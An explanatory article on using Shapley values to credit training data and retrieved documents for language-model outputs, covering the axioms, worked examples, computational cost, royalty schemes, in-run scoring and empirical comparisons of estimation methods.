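# Shapley-value credit for training and retrieved texts, and how reliable the scores are

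## How a text is scored by its marginal contributions

A language model writes by predicting one word after another, and its predictions depend on texts that other people wrote. Some of that dependence comes from training, when a developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts a large body of documents well. In many products, it also comes from documents retrieved when a user asks a question. The software searches the web or a private collection and adds a few documents to the prompt, the text given to the model before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Credit attribution assigns each text a number for how much it contributed to an output. One widely used number is the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants.

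Training texts and retrieved texts can both receive credit, as *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) points out, but scoring them requires different experiments. Every score compares the result when a text is included to the result when it is left out. Leaving out a training text, which may be a single document or everything one owner supplied, means retraining the model on everything else. To leave out a retrieved text, we delete it from the prompt and run the same model again, which requires one more model call and doesn't change what the model learned in training.

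### Why anyone wants the scores

One reason to score texts is to explain answers. A reader who knows which document drove an answer can decide whether to trust it, and an engineer can find the irrelevant or misleading document that spoiled it. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) gives both as motives, along with improving the search step. Citations already do part of this job, but inconsistently. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) cites a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models carried no attribution. Unlike a score, even a good citation only points to a place where a reader can check a claim, and the model might have made the same claim without seeing that page.

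Data selection was an earlier use, with models much simpler than today's. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) scored individual training examples and inspected them from the lowest score upwards. The mislabelled examples turned up early in all three of their datasets. Leave-one-out, which takes less compute and measures only the effect of removing one example from the full set, did reasonably well on one of the models and about as badly as random inspection on the other two. They also used the scores to choose which of 2,000 candidate patients to add to a medical dataset, and the model improved faster than when they added patients at random. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes the method as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality, but questions whether it is a good way to select data.

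Shapley values have also been proposed for dividing payments. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were helping to build a market in which hospital patients would submit medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and someone would have to divide the payment. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing royalties among the owners of copyrighted training data in the same way. For retrieved texts, the argument for payment comes from lost visits. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) quotes an estimate from the marketing firm Seer Interactive that click-through rates to ordinary search results are 62% lower when Google shows an AI-written overview. Payment is the most demanding of these uses because a publisher will want to know why its share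 was 4% and a rival's was 6%, whereas a rough ranking is often good enough for an engineer looking for a bad document.

### Coalitions and the value function

Shapley's formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what each player should receive, given what each group of players could achieve on its own. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) sets out the basic model, which needs only a set of players and a number for every group of them. Here the players are $n$ texts, and $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the full set. A coalition is any subset $S$ of $N$, including the empty set and $N$ itself. The value function $v$, which many papers call the utility, assigns to each coalition a number $v(S)$ that measures how good the result is when only the texts in $S$ are available.

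Nothing in the theory fixes what "good" means, and researchers have filled the gap in quite different ways. Ghorbani and Zou train a model on $S$ and take its performance on a test set, so that the value of an example depends on the learning algorithm and the performance measure as well as on the other data. A generated paragraph has no accuracy in that sense. Wang and colleagues therefore hold the output fixed and take the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on $S$ would produce it:

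$$v(S) = \log p_S(\text{output}).$$

Nematov and colleagues do the equivalent for retrieved texts. They keep the answer the model gave with all the documents in its prompt, then compute, word by word, the probability the same model assigns to that answer when the prompt contains only the documents in $S$. The scale is logarithmic, so equal ratios earn equal credit. A text that raises the probability of the answer from 1% to 10% adds as much as one that raises it from 5% to 50%.

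Patel and colleagues describe another option for retrieved texts, in which the answer may change. The model writes a fresh answer from each coalition, a judge model (a language model that grades answers) scores it, and the method subtracts the grade the model earns with no documents from every result. Suppose a retrieved page contains an error and the model repeats it. Under the fixed-answer function, that page earns high credit because the wrong answer becomes improbable without it. Under a grading function with access to the right answer, the same page earns little or negative credit. Both scores are reasonable, but the first measures how much the page influenced the answer and the second measures how much it improved the answer, so users have to know which function produced their scores.

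Subtracting the same constant from every $v(S)$ doesn't change how coalitions compare, so $v$ is usually shifted to make $v(\emptyset) = 0$. For retrieved texts, the empty coalition is the model answering from its training alone. For training texts, it is the model that existed before those texts were added. In the proposal by Wang and colleagues, this is a model trained only on public-domain material.

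### From marginal contributions to a score

The marginal contribution of text $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain it is the change in value when $i$ joins:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

A text has many marginal contributions, one for each coalition it could join, and they may differ wildly. A scoring rule has to boil them down to one number. The leave-one-out score does so by keeping a single one of them, the contribution to the set of all the other texts:

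$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The Shapley value is an average over all of them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of texts in $S$. The weights look arbitrary until one sees where they come from. Imagine the texts arriving one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely, and credit each text with the change in value at the moment it arrives. Among the $n!$ possible orders, the texts in $S$ come first, in any arrangement, then $i$, then the rest, in exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them. The formula is therefore the same thing as

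$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all orders $\pi$ and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of texts that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, introduced his own formula in this way, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

The orders are imaginary and unrelated to the sequence of documents in a prompt or of training data. *Interpreting output of Deep Nets*, a chapter in a textbook on deep learning theory, acknowledges that a random order of arrival seems meaningless for a training set and gives an equivalent method without one. Pick a size between 0 and $n-1$ at random, pick a random coalition of that size from the other texts, and measure what $i$ adds. The average contribution is the same, and this version shows that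 every coalition size counts equally. Leave-one-out uses only the coalition of all the other texts, which has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley average.

Scores can be negative. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model, pretrained on general web text, on different combinations of five text collections. They then scored each collection's contribution to producing a medical abstract. A collection of medical abstracts scored highest, a collection of full medical articles also scored high, and Wikipedia scored slightly above zero. EuroParl, which contains much text in languages other than English, scored below zero because adding it made the abstract less probable on average.

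### The four axioms

Shapley arrived at his formula from a list of conditions that a fair division ought to meet. Stated for texts, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$, they are these:

- Efficiency. The scores add up to the value of the full set, with nothing left over: $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N)$.
- Symmetry. Two texts that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same score: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
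- Null player. A text that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Additivity. For two value functions $v$ and $w$ on the same texts, the score under their sum is the sum of the scores: $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

Additivity applies to sums of value functions. It does not require the values of texts to add up, though people misread it that way, so two texts together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. In practice, additivity lets us total a text's credit across questions. If $v$ measures success on one question and $w$ on another, the text's credit under $v + w$ is the sum of its credits under each. Ghorbani and Zou rely on this when they treat a model's performance on a test set as a sum over test cases. Serrano regards additivity as the least normative of the four conditions,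 more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions, and that theorem is much of the argument for using it. Leave-one-out meets all of them except efficiency.

### Three texts, scored by hand

Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened, and the model cannot answer unaided. The software retrieves three texts. A and B both give the year, and C is about something else. Let $v(S) = 1$ if the model can answer correctly from the texts in $S$ and 0 if it cannot, so $v(S) = 1$ whenever $S$ contains A or B. Whatever order the texts are added in, whichever of A and B comes first raises the value from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit for that order. The other two texts add nothing.

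This time the user asks where the designer of the bridge was born. A names the designer but not their birthplace, B gives that person's birthplace but doesn't mention the bridge, and C is still useless. The model needs both A and B, so $v(S) = 1$ only when $S$ contains both. The credit goes to whichever of the two arrives later. The table lists the marginal contributions of A, B and C, in that sequence, for all six arrival orders.

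| Order of arrival | A or B is enough | A and B both needed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A, C, B | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| B, A, C | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B, C, A | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C, A, B | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C, B, A | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value (the average) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The subset formula gives the same result. With three texts, its weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one text and 1/3 for the coalition of two. When either A or B is enough, A adds 1 to the empty coalition and 1 to {C}, so its score is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. When both are required, A adds 1 to {B} and 1 to {B, C}, so its score is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2.

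These two opposite situations produce the same Shapley scores. Deleting A changes nothing in the first, because B is still there, but ruins the answer in the second. A scores 1/2 in both, so the scores alone can't be used to tell the situations apart. They match because reversing an order turns the first arrival of a pair into the last, and the Shapley value averages over every order together with its reverse. More generally, each of $k$ texts scores $1/k$ whether any one of them is enough or the answer needs all $k$.

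Leave-one-out scores do distinguish the two cases. When either text is enough to produce the answer, both score zero, the same as the irrelevant text. Wang and colleagues object to leave-one-out because two owners with nearly identical data would each receive next to nothing, however much the model depended on what their data had in common. When the answer needs both texts, the scores sum to 2, twice the value there is to share. Neither result is much use for dividing a fixed payment. But all the leave-one-out scores in the table exactly predict what happens if one text is removed, because that is how the score is defined.

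Real sets of documents mix the two patterns, and Shapley worked out an example of such a mixture in 1967. Some traders each own a right-hand glove and others a left-hand glove. A pair is worth a dollar, but a single glove is worth nothing. In the bridge example, this is like having two texts that name the designer and one that gives the birthplace. The birthplace text scores 2/3 and the other two score 1/6 each, so here the Shapley value does reflect which text is hard to replace. Leave-one-out gives scores of 1, 0 and 0. Shapley drew a similar contrast between his value and competitive pricing. Gloves in oversupply would fetch nothing under competitive pricing, but his value gives their owners a little credit for their bargaining power.

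This kind of overlap is common. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for a single query tend to repeat one another. Duplicates are also common in training data.

### What exact scores cost

Three texts have eight coalitions, which a person can check in a few minutes. In general, $n$ texts have $2^n$ coalitions, because each text is either in or out. Computing the exact Shapley value requires evaluating $v$ on all of them. Ten texts have 1,024 coalitions, twenty have more than a million, and fifty have more than a thousand trillion. Leave-one-out needs only $n + 1$ evaluations, one for the full set and one for the set without each text.

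With retrieved texts, each evaluation is a run of the model, so exact scores are feasible only for a short list of documents. Nematov and colleagues computed them for queries with ten documents each, which takes 1,024 evaluations per query. With 100 queries per dataset, that is about a hundred thousand evaluations for every dataset and model. The approximations they compared used 32, 64 or 100 evaluations per query. With training texts, each evaluation is a training run, and Jia and colleagues had in mind datasets with millions or even billions of entries. Wang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by treating each data owner as a single player and assuming only a handful of owners. Five owners form 32 coalitions, which requires a lot of fine-tuning but is feasible for a small model.

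Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, as the textbook chapter notes, even when the value function has a short description, so a fast method that works in every case probably doesn't exist. The usual alternative is to sample some random orders, record what each text adds in those orders, and take the average. For $n$ texts, the basic version needs on the order of $n^2 \log n$ evaluations to guarantee a given accuracy, and Jia and colleagues found a scheme that needs about $n(\log n)^2$. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the work further by abandoning an order once the value is close to that of the full set and counting the contribution of every later text as zero. All of these methods produce estimates, which satisfy the axioms only to the extent that they come close to the exact value.

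### Where the views part

Researchers agree on this arithmetic but disagree about what to do with it. Some keep the Shapley value for its axioms and try to estimate it better. Patel and colleagues instead change the value function to one simple enough for a computer to find the Shapley values exactly, which leaves open how well the simpler game describes what the model did. Others would change the averaging rule. Wang and colleagues, who advocate Shapley royalties, concede that efficiency loses its meaning once an owner's payment depends on the ratio of one score to the total. They suggest looking at semivalues, a wider family of averages that need not add up to $v(N)$.

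Several of these disagreements depend on facts that can be proved or measured. A text that never changes the result scores zero by the null-player axiom, but a text can also score zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. A zero therefore does not prove that a text had no influence. The bridge example shows that a high score need not predict what happens when a text is removed, and only measurement can show how often this happens with real documents. Training and the sampling of orders both involve chance, so the same text may score differently on a second run. An article may also score lower because it has ten near-copies on the web, or because the model had learned its contents before the search step fetched it. An owner who knows the formula may make copies on purpose to gain credit, a weakness that Wang and colleagues admit in their own royalty scheme.

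## The case for the Shapley value as the rule for sharing credit

Many rules could turn marginal contributions into scores, but only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. If a publisher asks why its payment should follow this rule, advocates can ask which axiom it rejects. If it rejects none, the scores follow by proof. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) give this as a main reason for preferring the Shapley value to other ways of scoring training data, such as influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out scores without retraining but have no comparable theorem to single them out. They think uniqueness settles which rule to use, and that the remaining problem is how to compute it.

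### Why only one rule meets the axioms

Shapley published the theorem in 1953, as part of his doctoral work at Princeton. Narahari (2012) gives a full proof in *The Shapley Value*. The proof splits every value function into very simple games, where the axioms allow only one set of scores, and then adds those scores up.

The simple games are unanimity games. For any group of texts $T$, a coalition in the unanimity game $u_T$ is worth 1 if it contains every text in $T$ and 0 otherwise. The bridge question that needed both A and B was the unanimity game with $T = \{A, B\}$.

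Multiplying this game by a number $c$ makes a coalition worth $c$ if it contains every text in $T$, and 0 otherwise. A text outside $T$ never changes the value of a coalition, so by the null-player axiom it scores 0. The texts inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all score the same. By efficiency, the scores add up to $c$, so each text in $T$ scores $c/|T|$.

Any value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a sum of scaled unanimity games, and there is exactly one way to write it as such a sum:

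$$v = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} c_T\, u_T, \qquad c_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

Each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty coalitions of $n$ texts has its own unanimity game, so there are as many games as values to match, and Narahari shows that none of the games is a linear combination of the others. The coefficient $c_T$ is what the texts in $T$ are worth together, beyond what smaller groups within $T$ already account for. For a single text, it is the value of that text alone, and for a pair it is $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})$, which is positive when the two texts complement each other and negative when they overlap.

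Additivity completes the argument. A text's score in $v$ has to be the sum of its scores in the separate pieces:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

At most one rule can therefore meet all four axioms. The average over arrival orders meets them, so it is that rule. For example, it is efficient because the contributions within any single order add up to $v(N)$.

The decomposition gives the same scores for the bridge examples as before. When either A or B is enough, $v = u_{\{A\}} + u_{\{B\}} - u_{\{A,B\}}$, so A gets 1 from its own game and loses 1/2 in the shared one, which leaves 1/2. When the answer needs both, $v = u_{\{A,B\}}$ and A again gets 1/2. The scores are identical, but the decomposition distinguishes the two cases because the coefficient on the pair is $-1$ in the first and $+1$ in the second. If two texts A and A′ both name the designer and only B gives the birthplace,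 then $v = u_{\{A,B\}} + u_{\{A',B\}} - u_{\{A,A',B\}}$. B scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and A and A′ score 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

Additivity, the axiom that Serrano doubts, can be defended. Narahari motivates a close relative of it with a cricket match in which the toss affects what each group of players can achieve. A player's expected payoff before the toss should equal the average of the payoffs after winning it and after losing it, weighted by the odds. A publisher that licenses its archive before anyone knows what users will ask is in a similar position. Anyone who still rejects additivity can instead require that a text's score depend only on its own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, that condition also makes the Shapley value the only possible rule.

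Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms single out the Shapley value even if we accept them only for the game at hand and the games we can build by adding and subtracting its subgames, rather than for every possible value function. A subgame is the same game with only some of the players.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou brought the rule to machine learning in 2019 under the name Data Shapley, and Jia and colleagues worked on computing it efficiently the same year. The players in Data Shapley are sources of data, and a source can be a single training example or all the data one institution supplied.

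Their version of the theorem contains a slip. They list the null-player, symmetry and additivity conditions but leave out efficiency, and conclude that any rule meeting the three must be the Shapley value up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out also meets all three, although they dismiss it for failing them. The proof above uses efficiency to fix how much the members of $T$ share in a unanimity game. Without it, a rule could hand out different totals for groups of different sizes. Leave-one-out, for example, gives each member the full $c$, whatever the size of the group. The case for the Shapley value over leave-one-out is therefore only as good as the case for making the scores add up to the total, which is strong when dividing a fixed sum of money but much less obvious when looking for bad data.

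Ghorbani and Zou's experiments also don't depend on the theorem. In one, they trained a model to predict a cancer diagnosis using 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health database. Removing the lowest-scoring patients and retraining improved the model's predictions. In another, they scored 22 health centres that had supplied the records. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative score for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease across the whole population, but the Nottingham patients with a diagnosis were not significantly older than those without one. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that these records weakened a pattern that holds elsewhere. A source can thus get a negative score because it differs from the rest, even if nothing is wrong with its records.

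### Royalties in proportion to the score

The Shapley Royalty Share, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the Shapley value to divide part of a model's revenue among the owners of copyrighted training data. They present it as an alternative to excluding such data from training or blocking outputs that resemble it, both of which can make the model worse. Under their plan, the developer keeps the data and the model's full abilities.

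The value of a set of owners $S$ is the log-probability of the output under a model trained on their data, shifted to start from zero by subtracting the log-probability under the public-domain model:

$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt})}{p_\emptyset(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt})}.$$

If training is random, Wang and colleagues take the average over training runs. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit means that the output became twice as probable. Owner $i$ then receives this share of the money:

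$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_{j} \phi_j}.$$

An owner whose data made the output less probable has a negative score, which Wang and colleagues set to zero before dividing each score by the total. Suppose that three owners' data together made an output 256 times as probable, which is 8 bits, and that their scores are 6, 3 and −1. Dividing by the total of 8 would give them 75%, 37.5% and −12.5%, so the third owner would have to pay for having taken part. With the negative score set to zero, the total is 9 and the shares are about 67%, 33% and nothing. The first two owners receive smaller shares because the third no longer pays. The payments are also no longer Shapley values, because setting scores to zero and dividing by a total both break additivity. They therefore need a separate justification from the theorem that supports the scores.

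Wang and colleagues tried the scheme on images as well as text. They trained an image model on a large collection of paintings that excluded works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four painters' works. The scheme gave the largest share of credit to the painter whose style an image resembled. When they asked for a mixture of styles, it spread the credit across the painters whose work the mixture drew on.

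The results are harder to defend when an output has little to do with any of the owners. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned another model on the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google and asked it for a Coca-Cola logo. The four brands received nearly equal shares, which the team considers the right outcome because it favours nobody. But the payment formula divides the owners' whole royalty in proportion to the scores, however small they are, so each brand would collect about a quarter of it for a logo that its data had barely affected. In their test on simple maths problems, every text collection except Wikipedia had a very low or negative score, so Wikipedia would receive most of the money.

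The formula divides only the owners' part of the revenue. To decide how large that part should be, Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer to the game as a player without whom every coalition is worth nothing. The developer's share is then larger when the owners are easier to replace. A single owner and the developer split the revenue equally. With two owners whose data are both essential, each of the three parties gets a third. If either owner's data would be enough alone, the developer gets 2/3 and the owners 1/6 each, the same division as in Shapley's glove market with the developer holding the scarce glove.

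A busy service couldn't run this calculation for each output. Wang and colleagues would score a random sample of outputs, average the shares and apply them to the day's revenue. The payments are then right on average if an output's price doesn't depend on who contributed to it. The developer still needs a separately trained model for every combination of owners. To reduce this extra training, Wang and colleagues point to a method that scores the texts while the model is being trained.

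### Scoring texts during a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues call this method In-Run Data Shapley. It depends on the fact that a language model learns in many small steps. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text, and the gradient of the loss shows how it changes with each of the model's parameters. At step $t$, the training software picks a batch of texts $B_t$, computes the gradient $g_z$ for each text $z$ in the batch, and moves the parameters $w_t$ a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

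$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} g_z.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The aim is to measure how much each training text helped the model predict a target text $y$, such as a test document.

Instead of one game for the whole of training, there is a separate game for every step. Its players are the texts in the batch. The value of a coalition $S$ is the amount by which the loss on $y$ would have fallen at that step if only the texts in $S$ had moved the parameters:

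$$v_t(S) = \ell(w_t; y) - \ell\Bigl(w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_z;\; y\Bigr).$$

Even this game is too large to solve by brute force, because a batch of 64 texts has $2^{64}$ coalitions. But the step is short, so a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives a good estimate of the change in loss. If we keep only the slope, the value becomes a plain sum over the texts in $S$:

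$$v_t(S) \approx \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_y \cdot g_z,$$

where $g_y$ is the gradient of the loss on $y$. In this approximation each text contributes the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value at step $t$ is simply $\eta_t\, g_y \cdot g_z$. The dot product of the two gradients is positive when a change that improves the model's prediction of $z$ also improves its prediction of $y$, and negative when the two pull in opposite directions.

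This first-order score has no term for interactions between texts. The next term of the expansion adds one for each pair of texts in the batch. It involves the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss on $y$ curves. A pair's term enters the value only if both texts are in the coalition, so it is a unanimity game on two players, and the Shapley value splits it in half. Adding up each text's halves, together with the term for its own curvature, gives

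$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t\, g_y \cdot g_z \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_z^{\top} H \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j.$$

Wang, Mittal and colleagues write both formulas with the opposite sign, as changes in loss, although their case studies treat high scores as good. The second-order correction lowers a text's credit when other texts in its batch push the parameters the same way, as copies would. But it covers only texts in the same batch, so it doesn't directly compare a document with a copy that the model trained on a thousand steps earlier.

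A text's final score is the sum of its scores over all the steps, which additivity justifies. A text that isn't in the batch at some step is a null player there, so its score for that step is zero. Because of efficiency, the exact scores of all the texts add up to the total fall in the loss on $y$ over the run. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the first-order approximation of the value function was generally off by less than 10% and the second-order one by less than 4%.

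Computing the formulas would still be slow if the software had to build a separate gradient for every text, since each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Wang, Mittal and colleagues use algebra to avoid this. In a simple layer of a neural network, the gradient for one example is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers: the layer's inputs and the sensitivity of the loss to its outputs. The dot product of two gradients therefore equals the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their sensitivities, and ordinary training already computes both lists. In their tests, training with first-order scores took about as long as ordinary training, and training with second-order scores took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing a gradient for every text.

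They then applied the method to training GPT-2 on the Pile, a public collection of text, with copyrighted material removed. To test whether a text can earn credit for an output that doesn't copy it, they chose a training document and had GPT-4 write new versions of it, from light paraphrases to a text that shared only its topic. They used each version in turn as the target. The table gives the original's average rank among about 320,000 training texts. The word-overlap column uses BM25, a standard search formula that scores two documents by the words they share.

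| Target text | First-order score | Second-order score | Influence function | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Same topic only | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

In the example Wang, Mittal and colleagues print, the original is a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting new musicians, and the target is a short story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. Word overlap ranks originals of this kind around 21,000th, while In-Run Data Shapley ranks them in the top 0.05%. They conclude that owners deserve payment even for outputs that look nothing like their work. The ranks show that these scores pick up more than copied wording, but not how much anyone should be paid, because a text ranked 142nd may account for a minute share of the total.

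The step-by-step record also shows when a text helped. For a mathematical target, general web pages scored positive in the first few iterations, when the model was learning basic language, then negative, and finally close to zero. Papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific articles, ended up with by far the largest share of the credit. In a separate run, about 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores. When the team deleted them and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer iterations.

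In-Run Data Shapley needs less computation than Ghorbani and Zou's retraining approach, and it also measures something different. Retraining measures what a text adds on average to the models that a training procedure would produce from different sets of data, while in-run scores measure what it added to one particular model, given the batches and random choices in that run. Wang, Mittal and colleagues argue that people usually care about the model that a company has actually deployed, which seems right for paying royalties on its outputs. They accept that retraining suits someone who wants to know what a text contributes to learning in general, and it also works for algorithms that don't learn in steps.

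In-run scoring also differs from retraining because each step's game starts from the parameters the real run had reached, after training on all the earlier texts. Suppose an early text teaches the model some notation, and later texts are useful only to a model that knows it. If we retrain without the early text, the model loses the benefit of both the early text and the later ones. In-run scoring gives the later texts all the credit for the progress made at their own steps, and gives the early text none for making that progress possible.

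The method also requires the developer to have the target text before training starts, but a royalty scheme has to score outputs that users request months later. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to approximate the scores. Their fast formulas work for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, a popular variant that rescales the gradients, so they use plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam.

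### Scoring retrieved texts by running the model again

Applying the same rule to retrieved texts requires no training, only a new run of the model for each coalition. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues defined the task in *ContextCite* as finding the parts of the context that led a model to generate a particular statement. Nematov and colleagues take their value function, the log-probability of the original answer, from that work.

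The log-probability of an answer is a convenient quantity to divide among documents because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. By additivity, a document's Shapley score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the separate tokens, so an engineer can trace the credit to a name or a date. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* also computes Shapley scores token by token.

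Exact Shapley scores meet all four Shapley axioms however strongly the documents interact. Otherwise, the rule would be useless for the overlapping sources it is supposed to handle. Nematov and colleagues write that the axioms generally fail for retrieved texts because the value of a set of documents isn't the sum of the documents' separate values. Additivity doesn't require that sum, and this common misreading leads them to understate the theoretical support for their own scores.

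Exact scores need so many runs of the model that most of the practical work has gone into estimating them from fewer. One approach, permutation sampling, averages what each document adds over some randomly drawn orders. The average is correct in expectation, and the scores add up to $v(N)$ even after a single order. But each order gives only one value per document, and these values can differ greatly between orders. For ten documents, 100 runs cover about eleven complete orders. Stopping each order early, as Ghorbani and Zou do, allows more orders in the same number of runs but introduces a small bias.

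KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to explain predictions by their input features, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for scores such that the value of each coalition is as close as possible to the sum of the scores of its members. With $v(\emptyset) = 0$, it minimises

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S) \Bigl[ v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

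over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, on the condition that the scores add up to $v(N)$. These weights have a special property. If the regression includes every coalition, the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values. Very small and very large coalitions count most. With ten documents, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

If we drop the useless text C from the bridge question, either A or B can still answer it. The regression fits each score as closely as possible to 1, the value of either text alone, but the two scores must add up to 1. The best fit is 1/2 each, which is the Shapley value. The fitted formula then gives A alone a value of 1/2 instead of 1, so a regression can recover the Shapley values exactly even when it fits the game's values poorly.

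In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of coalitions, so its scores are estimates. Its advantage over permutation sampling is that each run of the model helps estimate every document's score, whereas a run in permutation sampling helps estimate only the scores of the document just added and the one added next. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fit a linear formula to a sample of coalitions and use its coefficients as the scores. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues use the results so far to choose coalitions, and devote more runs to those that look informative.

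### How well the estimates work

Nematov and colleagues compared these methods with exact scores. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical one. Of the ten documents supplied with each question, five could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but could not, and one was irrelevant. Three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, generated the answers.

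The regression methods, KernelSHAP and ContextCite, reproduced the exact Shapley rankings well with 100 runs per question instead of 1,024. Their rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.95. Kendall's tau, a stricter measure based on how many pairs of documents are in the same order in both rankings, was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. Permutation sampling did worse with the same number of runs, as expected with so few orders. Most methods usually agreed with the exact scores on the most important document.

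Agreement with the Shapley value is useful only if the Shapley value is itself useful, so the team ran a second test that doesn't take it as the standard. For each question, they tried every group of two, three, four and five documents to find the group of each size whose removal lowered the probability of the answer most. They then checked what fraction of those documents each method placed among its top scorers. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across the three models and the four group sizes.

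| Method | Runs per question | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1,024 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.78–0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.77–0.83 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Permutation sampling with early stopping | 100 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.65–0.76 |

The best direct evidence here for averaging over coalitions comes from removing several documents at once. Leave-one-out misses documents that can substitute for each other. On Natural Questions, it found only about 60% of the five documents whose joint removal did the most damage, when picking five of the ten at random would find half. The exact Shapley value found 74% to 78%, which still misses about a quarter. ContextCite sometimes beat the exact scores, so a closer approximation of the Shapley value doesn't always give better results on this task.

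A third experiment used invented facts so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In one set of 20 questions, each answer required two documents in sequence. For a question about the salary of the most popular actor on a fictional planet, document A named the actor and document B gave the actor's salary. Every method gave B much more credit than A, on all three models and in either document order. One would expect the scores to be about equal, as in a unanimity game, because neither document answers the question alone.

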